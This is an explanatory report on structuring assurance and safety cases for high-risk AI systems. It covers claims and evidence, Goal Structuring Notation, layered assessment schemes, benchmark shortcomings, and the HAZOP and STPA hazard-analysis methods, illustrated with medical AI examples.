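# Layered Safety Assessment of High-Risk AI Systems

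## What is an assurance case, and why assess a high-risk AI system in layers?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, engineers call it a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and the practice has spread to medical devices, self-driving cars and AI.

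A high-risk AI system is one whose failure can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Under EU law, a system is high-risk if it meets the tests in Article 6 of the AI Act. Software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays is an example. Before a hospital relies on it, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough. Developers usually have a test score, and a good score matters, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. One way to organise the rest of the judgement is to divide it into four layers: the system in its setting, the way its makers developed it, its ability to withstand and recover from problems, and its compliance with the law. This is one of several possible divisions and is not an established standard.

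### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For AI systems, it also includes damage to people's fundamental rights. The guide defines a hazard broadly, as a potential source of harm. When analyzing a particular product, it works better to define a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that can lead to harm. For example, an insulin pump is in a hazardous state when it is delivering more than the set dose. The harm is the patient's dangerously low blood sugar, which may not follow if the patient notices in time.

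Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often an event then triggers the harm, and whether anyone can avoid or limit it. Residual risk is the risk left after all safety measures have been applied, and it is never zero. ISO/IEC accordingly define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Calling a system "acceptably safe" therefore always involves a value judgement that measurement cannot supply. ISO/IEC also recommend the term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because buyers might read the second as a promise that nothing can happen to them.

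### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is what someone asserts, evidence is the test results, analyses or records used to support it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its insulin pumps stay within 2% of the set dose. The evidence is a laboratory test in which forty pumps ran for a month and none strayed by more than 1%. The argument is that the forty were picked at random from the production line and ran at the temperatures and settings that patients use, so patients' pumps should behave the same way. Without the argument, a reader cannot tell whether the evidence supports the claim. The same test result from forty hand-built prototypes, for example, would support it very little.

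In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra trace this scheme to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described how people use a general reason to link facts to a conclusion. Other things being equal, they prefer deterministic arguments (a formal proof, an exhaustive test) to probabilistic ones (failure statistics), and probabilistic ones to qualitative ones (the staff were competent and followed a quality standard). Deterministic arguments are seldom available for the most important claims about a model that has learned from examples, because nobody can test it on every possible X-ray.

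A full case can contain a great many claims, so engineers often draw it. The most common notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, sets out its rules. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses it for an insulin infusion pump, and the example is small enough to follow in words:

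- A *goal*, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- A *context* fixes what the words mean. One context identifies the pump by its design document, another ties "routine use" to the user's guide, and another explains that "adequately safe" means that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- A *strategy*, a parallelogram, explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Hawkins argues over each credible hazard in the pump's hazard log, which yields three further goals: the pump's makers have adequately addressed the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.
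- A *solution*, a circle, is a reference to evidence, such as the report of a dose test. Every branch should end in one.
- An *assumption*, an oval marked with an A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

Assumptions deserve the closest reading. SCSC's example of a strategy that works through hazards includes the assumption that the list of credible hazards is complete. The pump argument depends on the same assumption. If the hazard log omits electric shock, all three lower goals can be true while the pump is still dangerous.

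A GSN diagram documents an argument but doesn't prove it. It is useful because a sceptical reader can point to the box or arrow that looks weak. Safety arguments need such readers because, as Hawkins points out, they are mostly inductive, which means the evidence can make a claim more or less probable but never certain.

### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases grew out of accidents. Hawkins names the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, all in Britain or its waters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Piper Alpha did the most to spread them offshore. The disaster killed 167 people, and the inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that the law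 should require the operator of each installation to submit a safety case to the regulator, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018). Regulations introduced in 1992 carried out some of the main recommendations, according to a review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

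This followed from a change in how British regulators worked. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews six industries and describes a shift over about twenty years from prescriptive rules to goals. Under prescriptive rules, a company shows that it has met each technical requirement the regulator lists. Under goal-based rules, the regulator sets the goal and the company has to argue that it has met it. Bishop and colleagues observe that compliance with accepted practice works well where the practice is based on long experience, and less well where technology changes quickly. AI very likely falls into the second category. Bishop and colleagues also note that the safety case method can be applied to more than safety, and propose the wider term "assurance case" for arguments about security, reliability and other properties.

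Assurance cases can fail badly. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Lord Cullen had instead wanted a safety case to first satisfy the operators themselves that their system is safe, and only secondarily the regulator.

### What a test score leaves out

A score on a fixed set of questions measures a model alone, but patients use the model themselves or through other people, and the results can be very different. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The study then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to work through the scenarios with one of the models or with whatever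 they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the comparison group. The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations examined closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Scores on exam-style questions about the same conditions were a poor guide to how users would do. In several cases a model scored above 80% on those questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

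The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and a newer one might ask better questions. Models also don't always make their users perform worse. In a randomised trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. A trial with 9,691 patients at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found no significant difference in treatment failure, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of the others. The users and the setting seem to matter at least as much as the model. Bishop and colleagues argued long ago that nobody can judge even an ordinary component's safety in isolation, because safety depends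 on the context in which the component operates.

The test data may also be unsound. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. By picking up patterns in the questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison on the held-out test questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems more directly. They kept each yes-or-no question the same but swapped the X-ray for another patient's, chosen to reverse the correct answer. Four systems responded to the image, but even they kept about half of the answers they had originally got right. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model,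 answered yes to every question, which scores 100% on the 452 questions in which the finding was always present.

An assessor can learn little from scores like these until someone has examined where the questions came from, which kinds of answers score well, and how the developers built the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the case.

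After release, the data or setting can also change in ways that make a model less accurate, which engineers call drift. For example, Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work in which medical image classifiers had learned to recognise scanner artefacts. Such a classifier could do well in testing and then do worse when the hospital buys new equipment. Simple technical faults can also cause errors. When Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images that they had not attached, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Asked repeatedly for diagnoses from nonexistent scans and photographs, Gemini 3 Pro often reported urgent conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload in a clinic could have the same result, and a benchmark in which every image loads would not detect the problem.

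Another question is who is responsible for a failure. If the X-ray software misses a collapsed lung after the hospital has connected it to a scanner that the manufacturer never tested, the fault could lie with the manufacturer for not warning against it, the hospital for not checking, or the doctor for not looking again. A percentage cannot show who is responsible. Cullen's first recommendation settled the question for oil platforms by putting the duty on the operator, and the national regulators that Sujan and colleagues describe can withhold or withdraw permission to operate.

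### The four layers

Each of these gaps needs a different kind of evidence, and usually different experts. A statistician who can spot a flawed test set may know nothing about night shifts in an emergency department. A layer is a group of claims that address the same kind of question and need the same kind of evidence.

| Layer | Question | Typical evidence | Who usually assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
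| System | Does the whole system, including its users and surroundings, keep risk acceptably low? | Hazard analysis, user studies, trials in the real setting | Safety engineers, human-factors specialists, practitioners such as doctors |
| Development | Did the developers specify, build and test the data, model and software well enough for others to rely on them? | Records of data sources, test results, checks for shortcuts, software reviews | Machine-learning and software engineers, statisticians, independent testers |
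| Resilience | Does the system stay safe, or return to safety, when faults, attacks or changes occur in use? | Fault and attack tests, monitoring records, incident reports | Reliability and security engineers, staff who monitor the system in use |
| Legal | Do the product and the organisations responsible for it meet their legal duties? | Technical documentation, certificates, records of who is responsible for what | Regulatory specialists, lawyers, public authorities, notified bodies |

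A notified body is an independent organisation designated under EU law to carry out conformity assessments, which check whether a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on the market. In the other layers, the developer or operator normally writes the case, and independent assessors then try to find fault with it.

The boundaries between layers are not sharp. A study of how radiologists respond to the software's mistakes belongs to the system layer, but a regulator may ask for it too. Other authors divide the assessment differently or prefer not to divide it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), for example, takes a whole-system approach. However the assessment is divided, its claims must together support one top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers a general wording for it: within its defined scope,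 and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks.

### Layers of assessment and layers of protection

Safety engineers also use the word "layer" to mean a barrier in or around a product that stops a hazard from causing harm. ISO/IEC rank these measures in a fixed order: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. The order reflects experience. A safe design is likely to keep working, whereas guards can break or people can defeat them, and users may not follow the instructions.

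In the X-ray software, a design measure might be an input form that cannot send a question without an image. An automatic check that blocks any report on an unreadable image would be a guard, and a warning in the manual would be information for the user. These three barriers are layers of protection, which act on the hazard itself. The four layers of assessment are groups of claims about the product, including its barriers, and all four can apply to a single barrier. For example, assessors would want to know whether the automatic check prevents false reports on a real ward, whether the developers tested it properly, whether it still works when the network drops, and whether the technical documentation describes it as the law requires.

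If two barriers fail independently and each lets through one dangerous event in ten, together they let through one in a hundred. Layers of assessment do not combine this way, because a sound legal file does not make up for a test set that a model can pass without using the X-ray.

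## How have published schemes divided a safety assessment into layers?

SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) notes that there is no universally agreed structure, format or notation for an assurance case. No published scheme appears to use exactly the system, development, resilience and legal layers, so that division combines ideas from several fields. The scheme that most resembles it, from the car industry, also has four layers, but different ones.

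### Four kinds of claim about a car

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers malfunctions, such as a controller that sends too much power to a motor. The standard requires a safety case, but gives no practical guidance on how to write or review the argument in it. *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013) reports that, as a result, car makers received long lists of requirements and documents from suppliers, with little or no explanation of why meeting the requirements would make the car safe. Often only the engineers knew the explanation, and assessors had to interview them to get it. Many safety cases concentrated on processes, and the worst were bulky documents that restated the standard.

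A year later, much the same group proposed sorting the claims in a safety argument into four layers. *A Layered Model for Structuring Automotive Safety Arguments* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2014) named the layers after the rationale for the safety requirements, the product's satisfaction of those requirements, the means used in development, and the environment in which people did the safety work. *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework* (Rivett, 2018) defines each kind of claim.

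An electric car from the 2013 paper makes them easier to follow. The hazardous event is that the car speeds up by itself while the driver is manoeuvring slowly among pedestrians. The engineers rated how often drivers are in that situation, how badly people could be hurt, and how hard the event is to control. Together the ratings gave level B on the standard's scale from A to D, where D demands the most rigour. The engineers then set a safety goal: the car must not exceed the acceleration that the driver has asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. Claims about this car could include the following:

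- *Rationale* (are these the right requirements?): if unintended acceleration stays within the limit, the driver can stop the car before it hits a pedestrian.
- *Satisfaction* (does the product meet them?): the car detects every fault that could cause too much acceleration, and limits the motor's output in time.
- *Means* (were the processes, tools and people good enough?): the engineers who tested the controller by injecting faults used a method rigorous enough for level B, and knew how to use it.
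- *Environment* (is the organisation fit to do the work?): the company's safety assessors do not report to the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

The rationale and satisfaction claims come from the 2013 paper, while the other two are illustrations. "Environment" here means the organisation, not the road.

The satisfaction claim rests on three comparisons inside the car. Two independent sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, and the controller compares their readings. The controller also compares the turning force it requests from the motor with the pedal position. The inverter, which converts battery power for the motor, compares the power it supplies with the controller's request. If the electronics detect an error, they limit the output to a fixed value that keeps the car within the safety goal. Engineers can test all of this on a bench or a track.

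None of those tests would show whether the goal itself is right. At the limit, the car gains about 5 km/h in one second beyond what the driver asked for, and the goal allows a smaller excess to continue indefinitely. Whether that is safe depends on how quickly drivers notice and brake. A company with excellent processes could build a controller that meets the goal perfectly even though the goal is too lax. Giving the rationale its own layer makes this mistake easier to find. It also lets an assessor challenge the goal before anyone has designed the electronics, when the goal is still easy to change.

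The layers are separate from the levels of a design. ISO 26262 works down from the whole vehicle to its systems and then to individual pieces of hardware and software, and engineers can make rationale and satisfaction claims at each level. A car maker can therefore write the argument as far as the general safety concept, and a supplier can continue it for the electronics.

The evidence that this helps is fairly weak. Birch and colleagues relied on their own experience as engineers and assessors and on one simplified industrial example. They did not compare assessors who had such an argument with those who did not.

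ISO 26262 also leaves out failures that occur when no part of a system is broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian. These failures matter a great deal for AI, and car engineers discuss them under the heading "safety of the intended functionality". In *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)*, Birch, Blackburn and colleagues (2020) extended the work to such failures on behalf of MISRA, a consortium that publishes guidelines for automotive software and electronics. Their example is a feature that drives the car in traffic jams. They divided the top of the argument by whether the feature is on and whether the car is within the conditions the feature was designed for. For example, if visibility suddenly drops while the feature is on, the feature has to hand control to an alert driver or bring the car to a safer state. They planned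 to sort the detailed claims by the same four themes as before, and left malfunctions and cybersecurity for later work.

### The York argument: ethics, system and model

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument from Habli and colleagues has at its top an argument that using the AI is ethically acceptable. One or more arguments about the safety of whole systems support this ethical argument, and arguments about the AI models inside those systems support the system arguments. For example, an aviation navigation service with equipment on the ground and in the aircraft might need two system arguments under one ethical argument.

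The ethical argument uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Its central claim is that everyone affected gets a fair share of the benefits, the remaining risk and any limits on their autonomy. An arrangement would fail if one group bore risk but got no benefit. The system argument has to show that the system is safe enough throughout its life, both inside and outside its intended operating conditions. It derives safety requirements from the hazards, and the model argument then has to show that the model meets its share of them. For a model with a specific purpose, the model argument uses AMLAS, a York method for machine-learned components. For a general-purpose model, it covers dangerous capabilities and the guardrails against them.

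One of their examples is a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. The emergency services might miss a fire, or they might go to a fire that does not exist and be unavailable for a real one. The requirements for the alert system include the following:

- It must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures in the area of interest.
- It must locate each fire to within 200 metres.
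- It must inform the emergency services within three hours of the start of a fire.
- It must not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

The engineers can then work out how accurate the neural network has to be, but some questions have to go to the higher layers. A more sensitive network will find more fires but also raise more false alarms, and the engineers should not decide alone which mistake is worse. The 5% of fires that the system may miss could also be concentrated in one region, perhaps because its vegetation was rare in the training images. This would not show up in the average, but someone working on the claim about fair shares of risk should look for it.

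Habli and colleagues also use the stack to criticise some safety arguments for frontier AI. Such arguments often examine what a model can do without considering where people will use it. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen can contribute to harm only if someone has the intent and resources to use the explanation. Evidence about that person's intent and resources has to come from outside the model.

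The BIG argument is a template that others have to fill in. Its ethical part is probably the hardest to fill in because, as the paper acknowledges, there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into specific requirements.

### Risk, confidence and conformance

SCSC's guidance recommends splitting an assurance case into three separate but linked arguments, with rules about what may go into each. It criticizes cases that put everything into one argument, because writers then include anything that might bear on safety, some of it "just in case". The argument becomes long and rambling, and readers overlook what is missing.

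The *risk argument* contains only claims about the system and its parts that bear directly on how a risk arises or how the design reduces it. It could include "The pump stops when it detects an overdose" but not "Qualified staff tested the pump", because staff qualifications do not stop an overdose. The claim about staff belongs in the *confidence argument*, which gives reasons to believe the risk argument. The *conformance argument* shows that the product meets the requirements of a standard or regulation. SCSC's example comes from DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software. The developers argue that certain arithmetic errors cannot occur while the program is running, to show that the software meets one of the standard's objectives.

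A conformance argument can refer to the other two arguments, but it should include no claims about whether the risk is low enough. SCSC says that conformance alone is never enough for a compelling case. Standards leave room for interpretation, and a developer can meet the letter of a requirement but not its intent.

The insulin pump argument from the previous section assumes that its hazard list is complete. One benefit of the separation in SCSC's scheme is that a writer can replace this assumption with a confidence argument, which explains how the team looked for hazards and why others should trust the search.

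This division only partly matches the four layers. The risk argument would include most claims from the system and resilience layers. The conformance argument resembles the legal layer, although many standards are not law. The confidence argument overlaps with the development layer but is broader, because people can also doubt the results of a hospital ward study or a simulated cyberattack.

### Four layers for a business plan

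*Four-Layered Assurance Case Description Method Using D-Case* (Kobayashi, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2018) also describes an assurance case with four layers, but it is not a safety scheme. Its layers are a company's management vision, management strategy, business processes and IT systems. It uses D-Case, a Japanese method for writing assurance cases that was originally about dependability. The four-layer method has 30 steps and is meant to show that the company can feasibly achieve its vision and strategy.

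For a hospital group, the vision might be shorter waiting times, the strategy faster scan reports, and the process having software read each X-ray first. The software would be the bottom layer. Every step in this argument could be correct even if the software missed collapsed lungs, because none of its claims are about harm to patients.

Kobayashi, Hikishima and colleagues (2019), in *A Proposal of Assurance Case Description Method Using Process of ISO 15288*, found that the earlier approach did not allow for work whose purpose changes along the way. Safety assessments have a similar problem. For example, if doctors start using software designed for adults on children, claims about its original purpose may no longer apply.

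### Other near matches

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the subject in a way similar to the four layers, drawing on experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They organise their analysis around four questions. What is the system? How good does it have to be? How should the consequences of failure affect the way people develop it? How much should we trust it? The first question includes the people and organisations around the technology, as the system layer does. They discuss recovery and resilience under the second, and the third corresponds to the development layer. None of the questions is mainly about law.

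*What Can You Actually Assure in AI?*, published by the AI assurance company Resaro, sets out a simpler scheme that separates the organisation that uses the AI, the technical product, and the effects on people. The scheme covers whether the people affected have a way to complain and get redress, which developers can easily neglect.

*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) starts with general laws and moves towards more detailed standards and procedures. It organises the rules for AI as a whole, whereas the four layers organise claims about one product.

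The table compares the schemes that divide a single assessment.

| Scheme | Its parts | Which of the four layers have no separate part? | What does it add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and colleagues (2014) | Rationale, satisfaction, means, environment | Resilience, legal | A separate check that the requirements are the right ones |
| Habli and colleagues | Ethics, system, model | Resilience, legal | Fair shares of benefit and risk |
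| SCSC | Risk, confidence, conformance | System, development, resilience | Explicit reasons to believe the other arguments |
| Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) | Vision, strategy, business process, IT system | All four | A link to the company's aims |
| Bloomfield and Rushby | System, required quality, development, trust | Resilience, legal | The question of how much trust is justified |
| Resaro | Organisation, AI product, impact | Resilience, legal | Redress for the people affected |

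A scheme with no separate part for resilience may still cover it. Birch and colleagues, for example, would put the electric car's response to a faulty pedal sensor under satisfaction, although it is a matter of resilience. The case for a separate resilience layer is that much of the evidence about an AI system's resilience arrives after release, as the data drift and attackers try new methods. The hospital's IT staff may see that evidence before the developers do. The case for a separate legal layer is that many legal duties fall on organisations, and testing the product cannot show whether an organisation has met them.

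The four layers have no separate place for the rationale behind the requirements, which was the main concern in the car industry, so an assessor has to look for it in the system layer. The scheme also has no ethical layer. Discrimination still counts as a harm, but an unfair distribution of benefits could go unnoticed.

### Are the boundaries arbitrary?

One objection is that important topics do not fit into any single layer. Cybersecurity could belong in the resilience layer because attacks happen while the system is in use, but an attacker can also tamper with the training data, which is a development problem, and the law may require security measures. Human oversight is also hard to place. Habli and colleagues discuss it in both their ethical and system arguments, while Resaro places it under impact.

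Some authors conclude that one argument should cover everything. Ward, Birch and Cousen (2017), in *Product Integrity Assurance Argument Framework for Vehicle Autonomy*, extended MISRA's approach to cover cybersecurity, reliability and how people interact with the car. They favoured a single argument because these concerns are interrelated. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written with the US Department of Defense in mind, combines safety, security, performance and legal requirements so that different offices share their analyses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI systems with physical bodies, uses a single case with subclaims on topics including cybersecurity, recovery and human interaction.

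Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, object to separate work for engineers and regulators. They consider AI in the safety components of industrial machines, which a notified body has to assess under EU law. They propose a single assurance argument that engineers use while designing, testing and operating the component, and that the notified body uses to check compliance. Companies often waste effort writing a second account of their product for the regulator, and the two accounts become inconsistent. Using a single argument could prevent this.

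These are good reasons to join the layers under one top claim and to let them share evidence. They are weaker reasons to abandon the layers. "Cybersecurity" and "human oversight" are topics, and a topic can contain many claims. A boundary is useful if each claim has one owner, who answers for it, and needs one main kind of evidence. When a claim seems to belong in two layers, it is usually two claims that someone has written as one. For the chest X-ray software, the split might look like this:

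| Topic | Claim | Layer | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Login checks do not delay urgent X-rays | System | Head of radiology | Timed observations on the ward |
| Cybersecurity | Nobody has tampered with the training images | Development | Machine-learning lead | Records and checks of the data |
| Cybersecurity | The software stops issuing reports if someone alters its files | Resilience | Security engineer | Simulated attacks |
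| Cybersecurity | The manufacturer has documented its security measures as the law requires | Legal | Regulatory specialist | Technical documentation |
| Human oversight | Tired radiologists still notice when the software misses a collapsed lung | System | Human-factors specialist | Study with radiologists on night shifts |
| Human oversight | The software saves a doctor's correction accurately | Development | Software lead | Software tests |
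| Human oversight | Radiologists can read every urgent X-ray when the software fails | Resilience | Radiology manager | Drills with the software switched off |
| Human oversight | The instructions describe oversight as the law requires | Legal | Regulatory specialist | Review of the instructions |

Other researchers have built responsibility into assurance cases. Yamamoto and Matsuno, in *A Consideration on Introducing Responsibility Attributes to Dependability Case*, proposed a method for assigning responsibility within a case. Saruwatari and Yamamoto (2013) defined a notation called d*, which treats the parts of a system as separate actors, and used it to write an assurance case for a lift.

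Some properties belong to the whole system and are hard to divide among owners. Suppose a warning about a collapsed lung has to reach a doctor within ten minutes. The hospital could allow two minutes for the scanner, two for the network, one for the software and five for the doctor. SCSC warns that such time budgets tend to be pessimistic, because every part has to allow for its own worst case. Testing the whole chain gives a more realistic answer, but no supplier can do it alone. Of the four layers, the ten-minute claim belongs in the system layer, and it needs an owner at the hospital.

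Separate owners can also make assumptions about each other that nobody checks. MISRA (2024) found this problem in road transport, where car makers, road authorities and other organisations each look after their own part, but none is responsible for making sure that the parts work together to prevent harm. MISRA therefore points out that the claims about the vehicle, the people in it and the road network could all be true while the claim about the whole service is false. For example, a car might rely on lane markings that the road authority has no plan to repaint. MISRA doubts that anyone will take charge of the whole system, and suggests that each organisation at least write down its main assumptions about the others.

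A hospital is in a better position than a road network because it can refuse to buy X-ray software until the manufacturer lists its assumptions about scanners, staff and image quality. Someone at the hospital then has to check that list and take responsibility for the top claim.

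## What does the system layer check?

The system layer covers the AI together with its users and surroundings. Assessors first define the system's purpose and boundaries, look for hazards, and decide how much risk is tolerable. They then divide the safety requirements among the AI, other equipment and people, and check whether the remaining risk is within the limit.

Most of the system layer's checks happen before anyone tests a model, and mistakes at this stage can kill people. Bloomfield and Rushby report that accidents to modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not deal with some hazard, and never from a failure to check that the finished system met its requirements. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

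In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants an AI aid that reads scans, 1 in 100 of which shows a certain disease. The aid marks each scan as normal or suspicious. A clinician then looks at the scan and either clears the patient or orders more tests.

### Intended use and system boundary

The intended use of the scan aid might be to find the disease in adults referred by family doctors, on two named scanner models, with a trained clinician looking at every scan. Each of these conditions affects the risk. For example, if a specialist clinic starts using the aid, and 5 in 100 of its patients have the disease instead of 1 in 100, the aid and the clinicians will miss five times as many people per 100,000 scans, even if they are as accurate as before.

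The system boundary determines what the assessors analyse. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends including the parts that the designers have some control over. For example, the designers of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot control the wind, so the boundary includes the release but not the wind.

Under this rule, a manufacturer and a hospital would draw different boundaries around the same product. The manufacturer controls what appears on the screen, but only the hospital controls how many scans a clinician has to read in a shift, so the hospital's analysis has to be wider.

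People often draw the system's boundary too narrowly. Bloomfield and Rushby would include the infrastructure that delivers updates and even people who use the system in ways its designers never planned. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

### What counts as a hazard?

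Leveson and Thomas give three tests for a hazard: it is a state of the whole system, it leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, and the designers want to prevent it. "Aircraft in flight" fails the last test because aircraft are supposed to fly. "Brake failure" fails the first because it is a component failure that could cause a hazard. An analyst who starts with brake failure may never ask what else could stop an aircraft from slowing down.

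For the scan aid, "the model misreads a scan" is likewise a cause rather than a hazard. The main hazard is that a patient who has the disease is recorded as clear. Two others are that a healthy patient is booked for a risky treatment and that an urgent scan waits too long. A short list is normal at this stage. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, and *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four for an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis.

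The next task is to find out how each hazard could arise. Two methods are common, and they tend to find different things.

### HAZOP: guide words

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. In 1963 three people at the British company ICI spent three days a week for four months examining the design of a phenol plant, and the method grew out of that exercise. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the international standard. A team from several disciplines works through the design under a study leader:

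1. The team splits the system into parts, called nodes. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), which adapts the method to machine learning, each node is a function.
2. It writes down what each node is supposed to do.
3. It combines a guide word, such as "no" or "more", with an attribute of the node, such as flow or timing. The result is a deviation, such as "no flow".
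4. For each deviation that could really happen, it looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards.
5. If the safeguards are too weak, it gives someone the job of improving them.

One function of the scan aid is to send a correct result for every scan to the right patient's record within ten minutes. A HAZOP of that function might include these entries:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence | Possible safeguard |
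|---|---|---|---|
| No | No result arrives | The scan waits unread | An alarm for scans without a result |
| Late | The result arrives after an hour | The patient has already gone home | A clinician reads urgent scans at once |
| Part of | The aid analyses only half the images | It misses disease in the other half | The aid counts the images before it starts |
| More | The aid marks far too many scans as suspicious | Clinicians stop taking its warnings seriously | A limit on false alarms |
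| Other than | The result goes into another patient's record | A patient with the disease appears healthy | The software compares names and dates of birth |

The guide words make a team consider possibilities it might otherwise skip, but they do not guarantee a complete list. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the results are questionable when the boundary is vague or too wide, and that adapting the guide words to a new field depends on the team's expertise. Hospitals rarely document their services as precisely as chemical plants do, so *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services*, which analyses an emergency department, uses guide words more loosely, as prompts.

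It can also be hard to see how a deviation in one part affects the next. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* points out that a team may therefore overrate a problem that a later step would correct, or underrate one that no later step corrects.

The most important limitation for AI is the assumption that trouble starts with a deviation from the design. Even if the scan aid delivered every result on time, to the right record and with the promised accuracy, a patient could go untreated because the clinician trusted one of the few wrong results.

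### STPA: unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person or a machine, acts on a process and uses feedback to keep track of its state. If the controller gets that state wrong, an accident can happen even though nothing has broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that is landing. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a false signal that the craft has touched down, so it switches off the thrusters in mid-air.

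The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they get.
3. Take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out scenarios that explain why this might happen.

For the third step, the handbook lists four ways an action can be unsafe. The aircraft examples below are from the handbook, and the others apply the same questions to the invented scan aid.

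| What goes wrong | Automatic brakes on an aircraft | Clinician with a scan aid |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The brakes stay off after landing | The clinician orders no tests for a patient with the disease |
| The controller acts in the wrong situation | The brakes come on during a normal take-off | The clinician clears a patient with the disease |
| The timing or order is wrong | The brakes come on too late after touchdown | The clinician orders tests too late for treatment to work |
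| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed enough | The clinician stops looking after checking the one spot the aid marked |

Every entry has to name the situation in which an action is dangerous, because braking is dangerous only at certain moments and clearing a patient is usually right.

In the fourth step, an analyst might find that a clinician cleared a patient because the aid had marked the scan as normal after analysing only half the images. The analyst would then add a requirement that the screen show which images the aid has analysed. In another scenario, the aid has been right for months and the clinician now looks at "normal" scans for only two seconds. Nothing has failed in the software, so a HAZOP of its functions would probably miss this problem.

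Leveson, who developed STPA, says controlled studies show that it finds more causal scenarios than older methods. But a longer list is not necessarily better, and an analyst can find only what the control diagram includes. Burton and McDermid (2023) note in *Closing the gaps* that STPA studies of automated driving had mostly covered the technology and its operators, and had neglected how managers and regulators contribute to accidents. For the scan aid, it would make sense to use HAZOP for data transfers and STPA for clinicians' decisions.

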